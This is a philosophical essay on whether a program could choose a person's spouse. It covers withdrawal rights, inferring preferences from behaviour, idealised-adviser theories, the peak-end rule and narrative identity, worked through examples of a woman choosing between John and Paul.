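The hardest case for a critic of binding delegation is a woman who has three times panicked and left a kind man shortly before moving in with him, and regretted it each time. She might reasonably want somebody to hold her to John, the man the algorithm chose. But if she later wants to leave him, other people may be unable to tell whether she is panicking or has soundly judged that he is wrong for her. Ulysses' crew did not have this problem, because he had told them beforehand exactly what he would say and why they should ignore it.

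In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill argues that the law should not enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery, which would bind him for much longer than Ulysses was bound to the mast. Mill's reason is that we respect a person's choices for the sake of his liberty, and by selling himself he would give up all later use of it. Dworkin reads this as an argument for restricting someone's autonomy in the short run to preserve it in the long run.

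Agreeing to marry whomever a program picks is not slavery, because the woman gives up only one decision, and she can take even that one back if she can divorce John. But the agreement becomes more like slavery the harder it is for her to get out of it. If she could neither refuse John nor leave him, signing once would determine where she slept and with whom for the rest of her life.

Mill says that his reasoning applies well beyond slavery, and he goes on to discuss marriage. Wilhelm von Humboldt, the Prussian philosopher and statesman, had argued that either spouse should be able to end a marriage by declaring that they wanted to, because a marriage fails in its purpose unless both spouses' feelings are in harmony with it. Mill thought this was too simple, because people who make promises lead others to rely on them, and there may be children. He thought these facts create obligations that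 matter, but he did not think they require someone to fulfil the contract however unhappy it makes them.

### What a right to withdraw has to include

A woman who delegates the choice therefore needs to be able to refuse John after meeting him, at any time until the wedding. An earlier deadline would make her decide before she had the most important evidence. After the wedding, she needs to be able to divorce him. John needs the same rights, since he may have signed up too.

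She shouldn't have to give reasons the program accepts. If it could reject her reasons, it would again be making the decision for her. People are also often bad at explaining their preferences, even when the preferences are sound.

Withdrawing also has to be affordable. Sunstein points out that, strictly speaking, people who face a fine remain free to do the forbidden thing and pay. A company could use this to claim that she was free to refuse John as long as she paid $50,000. It seems fair for the company to keep its ordinary fee for the search, but not to charge her a penalty for not marrying. English courts used to award damages against people who broke off an engagement, and Parliament abolished those claims in 1970.

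She also has to have other options if she withdraws. If the company has hidden Paul's profile, or told the other men that she is taken, refusing John would mean starting again with nobody. She should be able to find out, at least in general terms, whom the program ruled out, and resume the search on her own.

A right like this would still let the woman who panics agree beforehand to wait two weeks and talk to a friend before refusing John. That would help her as long as she stays unmarried until she says yes, because the delay then only gives her time to think. But if the wedding goes ahead unless she can hold out for the two weeks, the agreement is no different from the contract she was trying to leave.

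## What counts as a person's interests

A matchmaking program needs some measure of what is good for the woman it advises. If what is good for her depends on what she wants, as desire theories of well-being hold, the most plentiful evidence of it is her behaviour, such as whose profiles she opens and whom she agrees to see again. But people sometimes pursue things they don't want, or wouldn't want if they knew more. The program therefore needs a rule for inferring what she wants from what she does, and two reasonable rules can lead it to recommend different men.

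### How a program infers preferences from choices

The simplest rule is that people always choose what they prefer. It fails as soon as the woman picks an exciting man over a kind one on Monday and does the reverse on Tuesday. Researchers therefore usually allow for noise. In the standard noisy-choice model, which they also call Boltzmann rationality, the chance of picking an option rises with the exponential of its utility, a number for how much the person wants it. With two types of men, A and B, the chance that she picks A is

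P(A) = exp(u(A)) / (exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B))).

If the utilities are equal, she is equally likely to pick either option. The larger the difference in utility, the more reliably she picks the option she prefers. That difference equals the natural logarithm of the odds that she picks one option over the other, so a program can estimate it from her choices.

Say that A stands for exciting men and B for kind ones, and that she picks the exciting man 80 per cent of the time. The odds are 4 to 1, so the program infers that she prefers exciting men by ln 4, or about 1.39 units. (The units have no meaning of their own. They measure how strong a preference is compared with the noise in her choices.)

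Now suppose that she mostly uses the app late at night, when exciting men seem 2 units better for her than they are. The real difference is then 1.39 − 2 = −0.61, so kind men are better for her by 0.61 units. Without this bias, she would pick the kind man about 65 per cent of the time.

Collecting more choices of the same kind wouldn't help distinguish the two accounts. Ten thousand of them would give the program a very precise estimate of how often she picks exciting men, but a rate of 80 per cent fits both accounts equally well.

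This affects the accuracy gap. A program that ignores the bias will treat exciting men as better and always name one. On that assumption, she picks the better type 80 per cent of the time and the program always does, so the program is 20 points ahead. If the bias is real, she picks the better type 20 per cent of the time and the program never does, so it is 20 points behind.

If an algorithm treated every choice a woman made as showing what she prefers, without allowing for random error, it could never judge her interests better than she does. Whichever man she picked would count as the one she preferred, so she could never be wrong. Anyone who thinks an algorithm could judge her interests better has therefore accepted that her choices can be mistaken, and needs a way to tell which ones are.

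### Why behaviour can't separate wants from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem is general. They explain a person's behaviour with a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions, mistakes included. They give the observer a large advantage by assuming that it already knows what the person would do in every situation.

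Any behaviour is compatible with any set of wants, because there is a possible planner (a way of turning wants into actions) that produces exactly the observed behaviour no matter what the person wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when many theories fit their data, doesn't work here, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that the woman wants nothing at all. Another is that she is perfectly rational and wants everything she does, including losing her keys. A third is that she wants the opposite of everything she does and always fails to get it. And if the true explanation is that she wants a kind husband and is partly misled by excitement, an explanation that reverses both her wants and her way of pursuing them is about equally simple.

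The result has two limitations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and that length depends on the programming language. They also argue, but don't prove, that the explanations people find sensible are more complicated than the absurd ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that nobody can know what anyone wants. People judge each other's wants and mistakes constantly, and often agree. If a woman keeps going back to a man who shouts at her, her friends will think she is making a mistake, not that she enjoys the shouting. They can't have learned this from her behaviour alone, so they must be adding assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they are partly beliefs about what it is reasonable to want.

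Programs that infer preferences also have to make such assumptions. The noisy-choice model assumes that errors are random, so it goes wrong when someone repeats the same error. Evans and colleagues, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann describe, built a program that infers a person's preferences while also looking for particular biases, such as short-sighted planning and giving too much weight to the near future. Another approach starts with a model of a roughly rational person and adjusts it to fit someone who errs systematically.

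These methods work best when the goal is known. A chess program can identify a player's blunders because the player's goal is to win. A matchmaking program can't identify a woman's blunders in the same way, because it still has to work out what she wants.

The proof covers everything a person does, including answering questions. If the program asks her what she wants and believes her when she says a kind man, it is assuming that she is sincere and knows her own mind. That is often a good assumption, but her behaviour alone can't justify it.

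### Apps that give people what they use

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that online platforms can make their users worse off even when the platforms are only trying to please them. In its example, a party host may refill a bowl of crisps after a guest absent-mindedly eats them all, although the guest may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away.

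In their model, two systems make each user's decisions. System 1 is impulsive. If it likes the item on the screen, the user goes straight on to the next one. System 2 thinks ahead. It decides whether to open the app, but after that it has control only when system 1 has lost interest, and it then decides whether to stop.

Suppose a woman on a dating app gets 2 units of benefit from each profile until she has seen enough, which takes ten profiles on average, and nothing from any after that. Each profile also takes time that would be worth 1 unit to her elsewhere. If she always stopped when she had seen enough, she would come out 10 units ahead on average.

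The table shows what happens as the app gets better at appealing to system 1.

| Chance that a profile pulls her on to the next | Average profiles viewed | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 11 | 9 |
| 90% | 19 | 1 |
| 95% | 29 | −9 |

A company that measured success by profiles viewed would think its app kept improving. In the last row, she realises through system 2 thinking that opening the app makes her worse off, so she deletes it. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, engagement likewise rises steadily until users suddenly quit.

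More use isn't always a bad sign. A guest who finishes the salad may well want more, and the host can safely refill the bowl. Kleinberg and colleagues say that platforms need to find out which of their content is like crisps and which is like salad, and that small amounts of other data about users could help. They also treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and the woman might reject it because an evening of pointless flirting was, to her, the best part of her month.

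Large records of behaviour may also be biased towards system 1. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views mostly reflect fast, emotional reactions, especially where people make many of them. A dating app would then have thousands of examples of what catches a woman's eye, but few of what she thinks about it later.

Some designers have started asking people what they want. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks randomly chosen users how well the video they have just seen matches their interests. When Meta's earlier rules classed a video as matching someone's interests, the user agreed only 48.3 per cent of the time. A model trained on the survey answers raised that to 63.2 per cent. In a test with more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4 per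 cent and low ratings fell by 6.84 per cent.

The survey shows that watching something and being interested in it are different. But people answer it seconds after a video ends, with little time to reflect. Meta also still counts higher engagement and retention as successes. Similarly, a woman could rate an exciting man's profile five out of five and soon regret choosing him.

In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) got closer to reflective preferences, which they say emerge as people keep comparing their goals with what they actually watch. They distinguish these from stated preferences, which people can give on demand. Compass is a browser extension that changes users' YouTube Shorts feeds to match their preferences. Users tell it what they want to see more or less of, and it then asks them about videos it is unsure of. If someone watches several video-game clips and then dislikes one,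 it may suggest that they avoid such clips in future.

In a ten-day trial with 15 people, Compass users wanted to see 49.3 per cent of the videos in their feeds, compared with 20.3 per cent for people whose version left them to take the initiative. Compass users revised their preferences 11.5 times on average, while the others hardly ever did. The two groups rated their versions about equally usable, so the extra questions don't seem to have bothered Compass users much. The trial was very small, and these figures measure how well the feeds matched what people wanted to see, not whether watching the videos made them better off.

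### The woman who says kindness and picks excitement

Suppose the woman who picks exciting men 80 per cent of the time tells the program that she really wants a kind man. The program has to decide whether to go by her choices or what she says.

The argument for going by her choices is that she gives up an evening to go out with someone, whereas saying "kindness" takes no effort and makes her sound like a sensible adult. She may be sincere and still wrong about herself, like the people who explained why they preferred a photograph they had rejected. People's accounts of their own values can even change with the order of the questions, according to research that Armstrong and Mindermann cite. Any flattering view she has of herself is less likely to skew a program that goes by her behaviour.

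The argument for going by what a woman says she wants, rather than whom she picks on a dating app, is that a pick takes a few seconds and often reflects an impulse. When she says she wants kindness, she may be thinking of how her last three relationships ended. A program that goes by her picks would keep finding her men like those three partners.

There may also be no conflict. She might want excitement from a date and kindness from a husband, in which case the program has failed to distinguish the two. Or kindness may be hard to see in a profile. If she can tell from a photograph that a man goes paragliding but not that he visits his grandmother, her choices are very weak evidence of how much she cares about kindness. The program should then give her more information about the men and leave her preferences alone.

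Two kinds of evidence could help separate these explanations. The program could offer her a setting that hides the kind of men she says she regrets. If she leaves it on for months, self-flattery becomes a less likely explanation, because she is giving something up. The program could also look at whom she is still seeing after ten weeks, when she has had time to see how kind they are. If she usually stays with the kind men she tries, her longer-term behaviour supports what she says. If she leaves every one of them within a fortnight and feels relieved, that supports her choices on the app.

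Even these tests assume that a calm decision deserves more weight than one made at midnight, and that relief is a sign of having done the right thing. Most people, probably including her, would accept both assumptions. For a woman like her, her considered view, checked against how her relationships go over several months, seems a better guide than her swipes or a questionnaire.

### Railton's fully informed adviser

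A person's behaviour and stated opinions can both favour a choice that is bad for them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. No amount of attention to her behaviour or her considered opinions would reveal this, because both suggest that she should marry him.

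Theories of idealised preferences are meant to deal with such cases. Loeb (1995) traces them to two intuitions: what is good for someone must be connected with what moves them, and their informed motives are better than their uninformed ones. Railton (1986) gives a well-known version in *Moral Realism*, where A+ is a person, A, with complete and vivid knowledge of themselves and their situation, and no faults in reasoning about how to reach their ends. On this account, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want.

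Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, though he can't tell, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this and would want Lonnie to drink clear liquids, even though Lonnie finds them unappealing.

Railton asks what the adviser would want for Lonnie, rather than for himself, because the adviser's own needs are different. On the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to see a film. That person should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of them already knows and has no reason to look it up.

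On Railton's account, water is good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and circumstances, not because Lonnie-Plus wants him to drink it. An informed adviser would respond to those facts. This makes the theory more useful for an algorithm, which could look for the facts without simulating a perfectly informed person. It would need a few medical measurements to deal with dehydration, but to judge a marriage it would need to know how two people would affect each other for decades and which of those effects mattered most.

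The adviser could favor what the woman says she wants or what she chooses. It might know that her pleasure in exciting men always wears off by the first winter, or that kind men bore her so much that she ends up treating them badly. It might even recommend that she stay single.

The philosopher David Enoch has asked why anyone who bases a person's good on their desires should idealise, or correct, those desires. In a comparison reported by Sobel, he says people put a new battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, whatever the watch showed would be right and there would be no reason to improve it. Similarly, correcting someone's desires seems to presuppose that there are already facts about what is good for them, which the desires are supposed to track.

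Sobel replies that idealising is meant to let people know what they are choosing. Someone testing which ice cream they like best should clear their palate before each flavour, so that the taste of toothpaste or the previous flavour doesn't spoil it. The result still depends entirely on what they like. This is a good answer to Enoch, but the example works neatly because a person can try several ice creams in an afternoon and remain much the same person.

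### Lives that have to be lived to be known

Rosati (1995) calls Railton's A+ an "Ideal Advisor" and doubts that such an adviser makes sense. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, also uses ice cream to explain why. Choosing liquorice over peach doesn't change a person's tastes, but someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity is choosing which feelings to develop. To appreciate either life fully, they would already have to be the sort of person who lives it. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that it had no personality of its own on which to base a preference.

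Marriages can differ in this way. After ten years with Paul, the woman might love late nights, loud arguments and making up afterwards, whereas ten years with John might leave her finding all of that exhausting. Each version of her could describe her own marriage from experience, but it is hard to imagine a third version who fully feels the appeal of both marriages and still has a preference of her own.

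Rosati also objects that people may not care what the adviser wants for them. The adviser would need empathy to understand how much a woman's bluntness hurts her friends, but if the woman herself has none, she may not care what her empathetic counterpart wants. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers a related worry by arguing that the theory should count personal ideals among a person's motives. A blunt woman who wishes she were more considerate would then have a reason to listen to the adviser, though one who is happy as she is might not.

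In 1994 Sobel, who later answered Enoch, raised several objections to full-information theories. The first, as crazy88 and the co-author summarise it, is that a person has too many advisers. A person's outlook changes with age, so a woman's fully informed self at thirty may recommend Paul and her fully informed self at sixty may recommend John.

The next two objections concern lives that people can judge only by living them. Living one such life may leave a person unable to experience another without bias. The adviser might avoid this by living each life with its memories of the others erased, then recovering all its memories at the end. But remembering a marriage to Paul after a happy marriage to John might be very different from having known only the marriage to Paul. This process might also drive the adviser mad. Finally, an adviser used to perfect knowledge might find ordinary human life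 so limited that it thought the person would be better off dead.

In a passage quoted by Murphy (1999), Sobel goes further, writing that the limitations the theory removes play a fundamental part in shaping how people can value things. For example, a woman may treasure her first months with John partly because she doesn't know how things will turn out, and an adviser who has always known may be unable to see what was so good about those months.

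Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that the adviser is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible. He also points out that her arguments apply to an adviser who knows everything, but not to one who knows only what the woman herself is capable of knowing. Such an adviser could find out about Paul's debts, or how John's former girlfriends talk about him, without having lived through two marriages.

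Railton saw that the adviser's wishes might not be definite enough and suggested working them out in steps. People can often say how one new fact would change what someone wants. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, for example, he would stop wanting to act on his craving. Adding facts one at a time might eventually lead to the fully informed Lonnie, provided their order makes no difference, which Railton admits is a big assumption. That assumption is especially doubtful in love. A woman might never agree to a date with Paul if she heard about his debts before meeting him, but might offer to help him pay if she heard about them a year later.

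crazy88 and the co-author have a different reply, which suits algorithms better. A definition of a person's good has to be right in every case, but a method for estimating it only has to be right often enough to be useful. They suggest simulating several versions of the person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and letting them vote and bargain like a parliament. No version has to live more than one life, so nobody's memory has to be erased. But somebody has to decide who gets a seat. If the younger versions of the woman prefer Paul and the older ones prefer John, a programmer could decide her marriage by adding a few more sixty-year-olds. And since no member has lived all the lives, they may all misjudge the ones they haven't.

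The objections matter most when each of two lives would turn the woman into someone who prefers it, and much less when every version of her would agree. If marriage to the high-school sweetheart would be miserable on any outlook she might come to have, we can conclude that she should avoid it without appealing to an impossible adviser. An algorithm that aims at idealised preferences could therefore have good grounds for ruling some men out, but much weaker grounds for ranking the rest.

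### Subtracting the mistakes

Since nobody can interview a fully informed adviser, designers are likely to take a shortcut by correcting a person's choices for known biases and treating the result as what the person really wants. In the late-night example, this meant subtracting 2 units from the woman's apparent preference for exciting men.

Many economists want to judge how well off people are by the people's own preferences, to avoid paternalism. But as Thoma (2020) explains, people often choose differently in different contexts, even when the difference seems irrelevant to the choice. Behavioural economists often treat these inconsistencies as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them.

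Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this "preference purification" and criticise it in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They argue that it treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, which distorts the agent's consistent preferences before they become actions. Purification means removing the shell, but psychology gives little reason to believe there is such an agent inside.

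The charge is a particular problem for matchmaking. Suppose a program corrects a woman's choice by removing the influence of the late hour, then the order of the photographs, then her fear of being alone, then her weakness for men who remind her of her first boyfriend. The first two corrections seem harmless. But the fear of being alone may be a large part of why she wants to marry at all. If the program removes everything except cool reasoning, there may be no wish for a husband left to satisfy.

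*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends preference purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. On the structural account, purifying someone's preferences doesn't require a hidden agent who reasons perfectly.

The woman's attitudes might be inconsistent in this way. Suppose she wants to marry the kinder man and believes that John is kinder than Paul, yet wants to marry Paul. A program can point this out without assuming that she has a more rational inner self. But she could restore consistency by choosing John, by admitting that something matters more to her than kindness, or by deciding that she had been wrong about John. Structural rationality requires one of these changes but does not specify which.

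The charge is also weak when the mistake is about a plain fact. If the woman thinks Paul is divorced and he is still married, telling her the truth corrects what she herself would call a mistake. The charge is much stronger when the supposed mistake is how much weight she gives to something, as in Harari's example, where Google gives looks less weight than she does.

A program could show the user each correction before making it. She might agree to let it ignore anything she did after eleven at night, but refuse to let it correct for her attraction to men like her first boyfriend. She would then be choosing the normative assumptions herself. But if she accepted a correction on Sunday morning and cancelled it on Friday night, the program would still have to decide how to treat her answers.

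## The self that lives the moments and the self that tells the story

A woman may remember a relationship differently from how it felt while it lasted, and she may never notice the conflict. It is easier for her to see that she has changed her mind when she gives the program one instruction on Sunday and cancels it on Friday. Harari's argument for trusting algorithms relies on the conflict between experience and memory, and the best-known evidence for that conflict comes from experiments on pain.

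### Cold water and colonoscopies

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 male students to hold one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In a longer trial, the students held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the researchers warmed the water by about a degree, which left it still painful, but less so. Given the choice of which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, although it added more pain to that of the shorter one.

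More than half of the students knew which trial had lasted longer, but this had little to do with which one they chose. One of them muttered that his choice didn't seem to make much sense. The researchers called the preference a mistake because they doubted that any student, after 60 seconds in the cold water, would have refused a towel to stay in for another 30.

Patients remember medical procedures in a similar way. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), in *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments*, studied 154 people having a colonoscopy and 133 having lithotripsy, which breaks up hard masses such as kidney stones. The patients rated their pain during the procedure and afterwards judged the total amount. Their judgements were strongly related to the pain at its worst and in the last three minutes. The colonoscopies lasted from four minutes to more than an hour, yet patients didn't remember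 the long ones as particularly bad. Kahneman and colleagues report that doctors and nurses who had watched the colonoscopies judged them in the same way.

People judge a past experience by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last moment, a pattern psychologists call the peak-end rule. They largely ignore how long the experience went on, which is known as duration neglect. Pleasant experiences show duration neglect too. *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993) reports it in people who watched films that ranged from penguins at play to an amputation.

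Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested whether doctors could use the rule. They randomly divided 682 patients into two groups. For one group, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which made the procedure longer but its ending milder. These patients rated the pain of the final minutes at 1.7 out of 10, compared with 2.5 in the other group, and the discomfort of the whole procedure at 4.4, compared with 4.9. Over about five years, 53 per cent of them came back for another colonoscopy, compared with 48 per cent of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and it became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the patients' history, their reasons for having the procedure and what the doctors found.

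A better ending improved the memory by only half a point. In the same trial, patients' memories correlated more strongly with their average pain (0.56) than with their worst pain (0.44) or their final pain (0.33). *All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak-end measure and people's later judgements. The plain average correlated with those judgements about as strongly, and duration had almost no effect.

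The peak-end rule may also work less well for years of life than for minutes of pain, so applying it to a marriage is a guess. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on the rule's limits. The average of people's experience best predicts how they later rate a whole day, or a holiday of up to 16 days. The influence of peaks and endings weakens somewhere between three and seven weeks afterwards, as people rely more on general knowledge about the event. Duration also matters more when something draws attention to it, as anniversaries might for a couple.

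### Harari's case against the narrating self

In *Homo Deus*, Harari uses these experiments to argue that the narrating self is a poor guide. He thinks people make most important decisions, including the choice of a partner, as narrators. If so, a woman comparing two former boyfriends is judging them by a few extreme moments and the break-ups. Google would have a record of every evening, and Harari says the peak-end rule would not mislead it. He concludes that such a system would deserve more trust than the narrating self.

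He has another complaint that fits marriage better. He thinks people would often rather go on suffering than admit their past suffering was pointless, and that this keeps some of them in bad marriages. A woman who has spent ten unhappy years with Paul might stay for an eleventh so the first ten won't have been wasted.

The self that tells the story both remembers and judges, and a complete record helps only with remembering. Suppose a woman thinks of her years with John as grim because the last one was. A program could show her old messages and photographs, and she might realise she had been unfair to him. Or she might look through everything, accept that most of it was happy, and still say the relationship went badly. She would no longer be misremembering anything, so the program's better memory would give it no advantage over her.

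A distorted memory doesn't always lead to a bad decision either. In The Millions' *Five Ways 'Homo Deus' by Yuval Noah Harari Changed My Life*, a mother wonders why the pain of her first labour didn't stop her from having another child. She attributes this partly to the peak-end rule, and says her love for her baby had overridden the more accurate memories. Few parents in her position would call having a second child a mistake.

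### Two relationships of eleven years

Imagine that a woman could have either of two eleven-year relationships, and that a program knows exactly how she would feel in both. On a scale from 0 to 10, she would rate relationship X at 7 for ten years and 2 in the last year. She would rate relationship Y at 5 for ten years and 8 in the last year.

| Method of scoring | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all eleven years | 72 | 58 |
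| Average year | 6.5 | 5.3 |
| Average of the peak and the end | 4.5 | 8 |

X peaks at 7 and ends at 2, so its peak-end average is 4.5. Y peaks at 8 in its last year, so its average is 8. A program that maximised the sum would choose X, and one that maximised the peak-end average would choose Y.

The middle row shows how much this conflict depends on the peak-end rule. If people remember long relationships by their average, as they seem to remember days and holidays, she would look back more fondly on X, and the two selves would agree. They could still disagree about relationships of different lengths. Mason, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs between remembering and online evaluation in retrospective evaluation*, note that people seem to remember an experience by averaging its parts instead of adding them up. If so, adding five years at 6 to a relationship that had been at 7 would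 make her remember it less fondly, even though she enjoyed those years.

The program already has every rating and an accurate prediction of which relationship she will remember more fondly, so better sensors would not tell it whether to choose X or Y. X felt better for most of the time, but she may be gladder to have had Y. The choice depends on how much each of these facts should count. A follower of Bentham will say that only the sum of the ratings matters, but that is a theory of what is good for people, and a heart monitor can't confirm it. Adding the ratings also assumes that going from 2 to 3 is worth as much as going from 7 to 8, which a rating scale doesn't guarantee.

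Asking her doesn't settle the question either, because her answer may depend on when the program asks. In the fifth year of X she might say that she couldn't have chosen better, and in the eleventh that she wished she had never met him. Both times she would be answering as a narrator, since judging a whole relationship means looking beyond the present moment. Harari's Google predicts that the person will be "more satisfied" with John in the long run, but we usually find out whether people are satisfied by asking them, so his Google may be serving the narrator he wants it to replace.

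A program that adds up moments also does more than defer to the experiencing self. The woman's experiencing self lives through each year of X but never experiences a total of 72. The program's designers decided that ten good years make up for a bad one. This is awkward for Harari, who describes experiences as flashes that disappear at once and don't add up to any lasting self. If he is right, it is hard to say who the 72 is better for.

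Someone who favours adding could try to satisfy the narrator by counting memories as experiences too. Suppose she lives for another thirty years, and remembering Y makes each year half a point better than remembering X would. That adds 15 points to Y, slightly more than X's lead of 14, so the program should now choose Y. But this method counts only the pleasure of remembering, so if the program predicted that she would lose her memory the day after the relationship ended, it would choose X again. Anyone who thinks the ending matters in itself will find it strange that losing her memory should change the recommendation.

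Maximising the peak-end average has its own problem, because the program could raise its score by improving only the ending. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* (Armitage, 2025) argues that doctors are unacceptably paternalistic if they prolong a painful procedure to improve the patient's memory of it without saying so, since patients would probably care about the extra pain and can't refuse something they don't know about. The same objection would apply to a program that secretly persuaded an unhappy couple to stay together for one more, slightly better year so that they would remember the marriage more fondly.

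### In defence of the narrator

The philosopher David Velleman argues in *Well-Being and Time* (1991) that the value of a life is not the sum of the value of its moments. One of his examples compares two lives that each contain ten troubled years of marriage followed by contentment. In the first, the person divorces, marries someone else happily and regards the troubled years as a dead loss. In the second, the troubled years lead to happiness with the same spouse, and the person regards them as the foundation of that happiness. Velleman thinks later events can change what earlier ones contribute to a life, although they can't change how the earlier events felt.

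On this view, whether Y is better than X depends partly on why Y's last year was good. The last year would give the earlier ones a point if the couple had spent ten years slowly learning to talk to each other, but not if they had won the lottery. Y's sum is 58 and its peak-end average is 8 in either case, so neither number measures what Velleman cares about. He isn't defending bad memory, and a program applying his view would have to identify how the years were connected.

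Many people judge lives in a similar way. *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives* describes research by Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001), whose participants gave great weight to the ending when rating how good whole lives were. They rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly above one that continued for some mildly pleasant years. Events after a person's death can also change people's judgments of how good that life was, although they add no moments to it.

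These findings show that people don't judge lives by adding up moments, but not that people are right not to. Someone who favours adding could say that people make the same mistake about whole lives as they do in the cold-water experiment. For instance, it is odd to think that a few more pleasant years would have spoiled a wonderful life, even if it may seem reasonable to regret that the life ended early. Velleman's example is more convincing because the person has a reason to value the troubled years differently, whereas the extra 30 seconds in the cold-water experiment led to nothing.

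Marya Schechtman makes a stronger claim for the narrator in *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), where she holds that the story people tell about themselves partly makes them who they are. *Technology, Personal Information, and Identity* explains that, on this kind of view, people connect their past, character and goals into a continuing story, most of which stays in the background. Seeing themselves as lasting through time lets them plan, take responsibility for what they did and care specially about their own future. These abilities matter when someone promises to spend their life with another person.

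Schechtman requires that people be able to explain at least parts of their life story to others, and that the story fit the facts. A man can't reasonably trust all his old text messages except the ones that show he was less helpful than he thought. So a program's records can rightly force him to revise his story.

The same facts can still support more than one story. *Technology, Personal Information, and Identity* gives the example of a health tracker that shows a temperature of 39°C. The reading means one thing for a teething toddler and another for a worker who can't afford to stay at home. Similarly, a program may record that a woman and John spend four evenings a week apart, which could mean that they are growing distant or that they trust each other.

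The story can also change how the moments feel. A runner who has trained for months experiences a record time differently from someone who was just out for a run. A year with John might feel like a 5 if the woman thinks the relationship is going nowhere and a 6 if she thinks they are saving for a house. This is a problem for Harari, because a system can't bypass the narrator by recording how each moment feels if her story has already affected the feeling.

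### People who don't live by stories

Galen Strawson rejects much of this in *Against Narrativity* (2004). He denies that everyone experiences their life as a story, or that everyone should. He distinguishes Diachronic people, who naturally think of themselves as something that was there in the past and will be there in the future, from Episodic people, who don't. Strawson says he is Episodic. He knows he has a past, but he has little sense that his present self was there when it happened. He also thinks that the more people retell their lives, the further they risk moving from an accurate understanding of themselves.

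If the woman were like Strawson, she might not care much whether her relationship had a good ending, and X could suit her better. She might also be a good wife. Strawson thinks a gift for friendship shows in how someone is in the present and doesn't require them to value the past they share with a friend. If the same is true of marriage, shared history matters less to love than Kolodny believes.

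A defender of Schechtman could reply that even Episodic people have a story in the background, because they expect the future to follow from the past. Strawson answers, rightly it seems, that if planning ahead is enough for a story, then making coffee is a story too, and the claim becomes trivial. But he relies mostly on his own experience and on writers such as Montaigne, which can't show how common Episodic people are. Even an Episodic woman who makes a marriage vow has to accept that it will still bind her in twenty years, which she can do by taking responsibility for her promises without turning her life into a story.

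A program could try to find out which kind of person she is and choose X or Y accordingly. That would be more considerate than using one formula for everyone, but not neutral. A strict follower of Bentham would say X is better for her however much she cares about endings, while Velleman's view might favour Y even if she never thinks about her life as a whole.

### Leuenberger on finding and making an identity

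So far the program has looked for facts about the woman, such as her feelings, her memories and her temperament. In *AI 'can stunt the skills necessary for independent self-creation'*, an excerpt from her 2024 essay, the ethicist Muriel Leuenberger accepts that AI might come to describe people's values and character more accurately than they can. But she objects that an AI that tells people who they are and what to do treats identity as information to be found, when people also make their identity by choosing.

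Leuenberger draws on existentialists such as Jean-Paul Sartre, who denied that human beings have a fixed nature that settles who they should be. Nobody can choose where they were born or change what they said yesterday. Within such limits, she says, people are free to decide what is meaningful to them and must take responsibility for it. Their actions are more than a way of seeking well-being, because by acting they choose what kind of person to be. A woman choosing between John and Paul may be deciding how much calm or adventure to have in her life and how much to care about each. Choosing a partner only to maximise either score would ignore that decision.

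She also worries that recommendations can keep people from changing. Someone who moves to a city that makes them unhappy may take up a new hobby there and change for the better. An AI that matched everything to their existing tastes would have prevented this. It could even make people fit its predictions by repeatedly recommending things based on them.

Leuenberger calls blindly following AI a moral failure because it means giving up responsibility for who one is. That seems too harsh. If a woman asked a wise aunt to choose her husband, we might think her timid, but it is hard to see what duty she would have neglected. Leuenberger does allow AI to act as a mirror and suggest what to do, as long as people stay in charge and decide for themselves what the facts about them mean.

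### Making a choice one's own afterwards

A woman who lets a program choose her husband may give up less of her role in shaping who she is than Leuenberger's argument seems to suggest. Some people in arranged marriages seem to make a spouse they didn't choose part of who they are. A bride may accept the man her parents found and later come to think of the marriage as her own. She learns to read his moods, moves to another country with him and takes his side against his brothers. If someone asks her at sixty why she is with him, she may not mention her parents.

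Leuenberger's own view allows for this. If it is up to people to decide what the facts about them mean, one of those facts could be that a program picked John. Schechtman's view also allows a woman's story of her marriage to begin with a choice she didn't make, provided the story is true.

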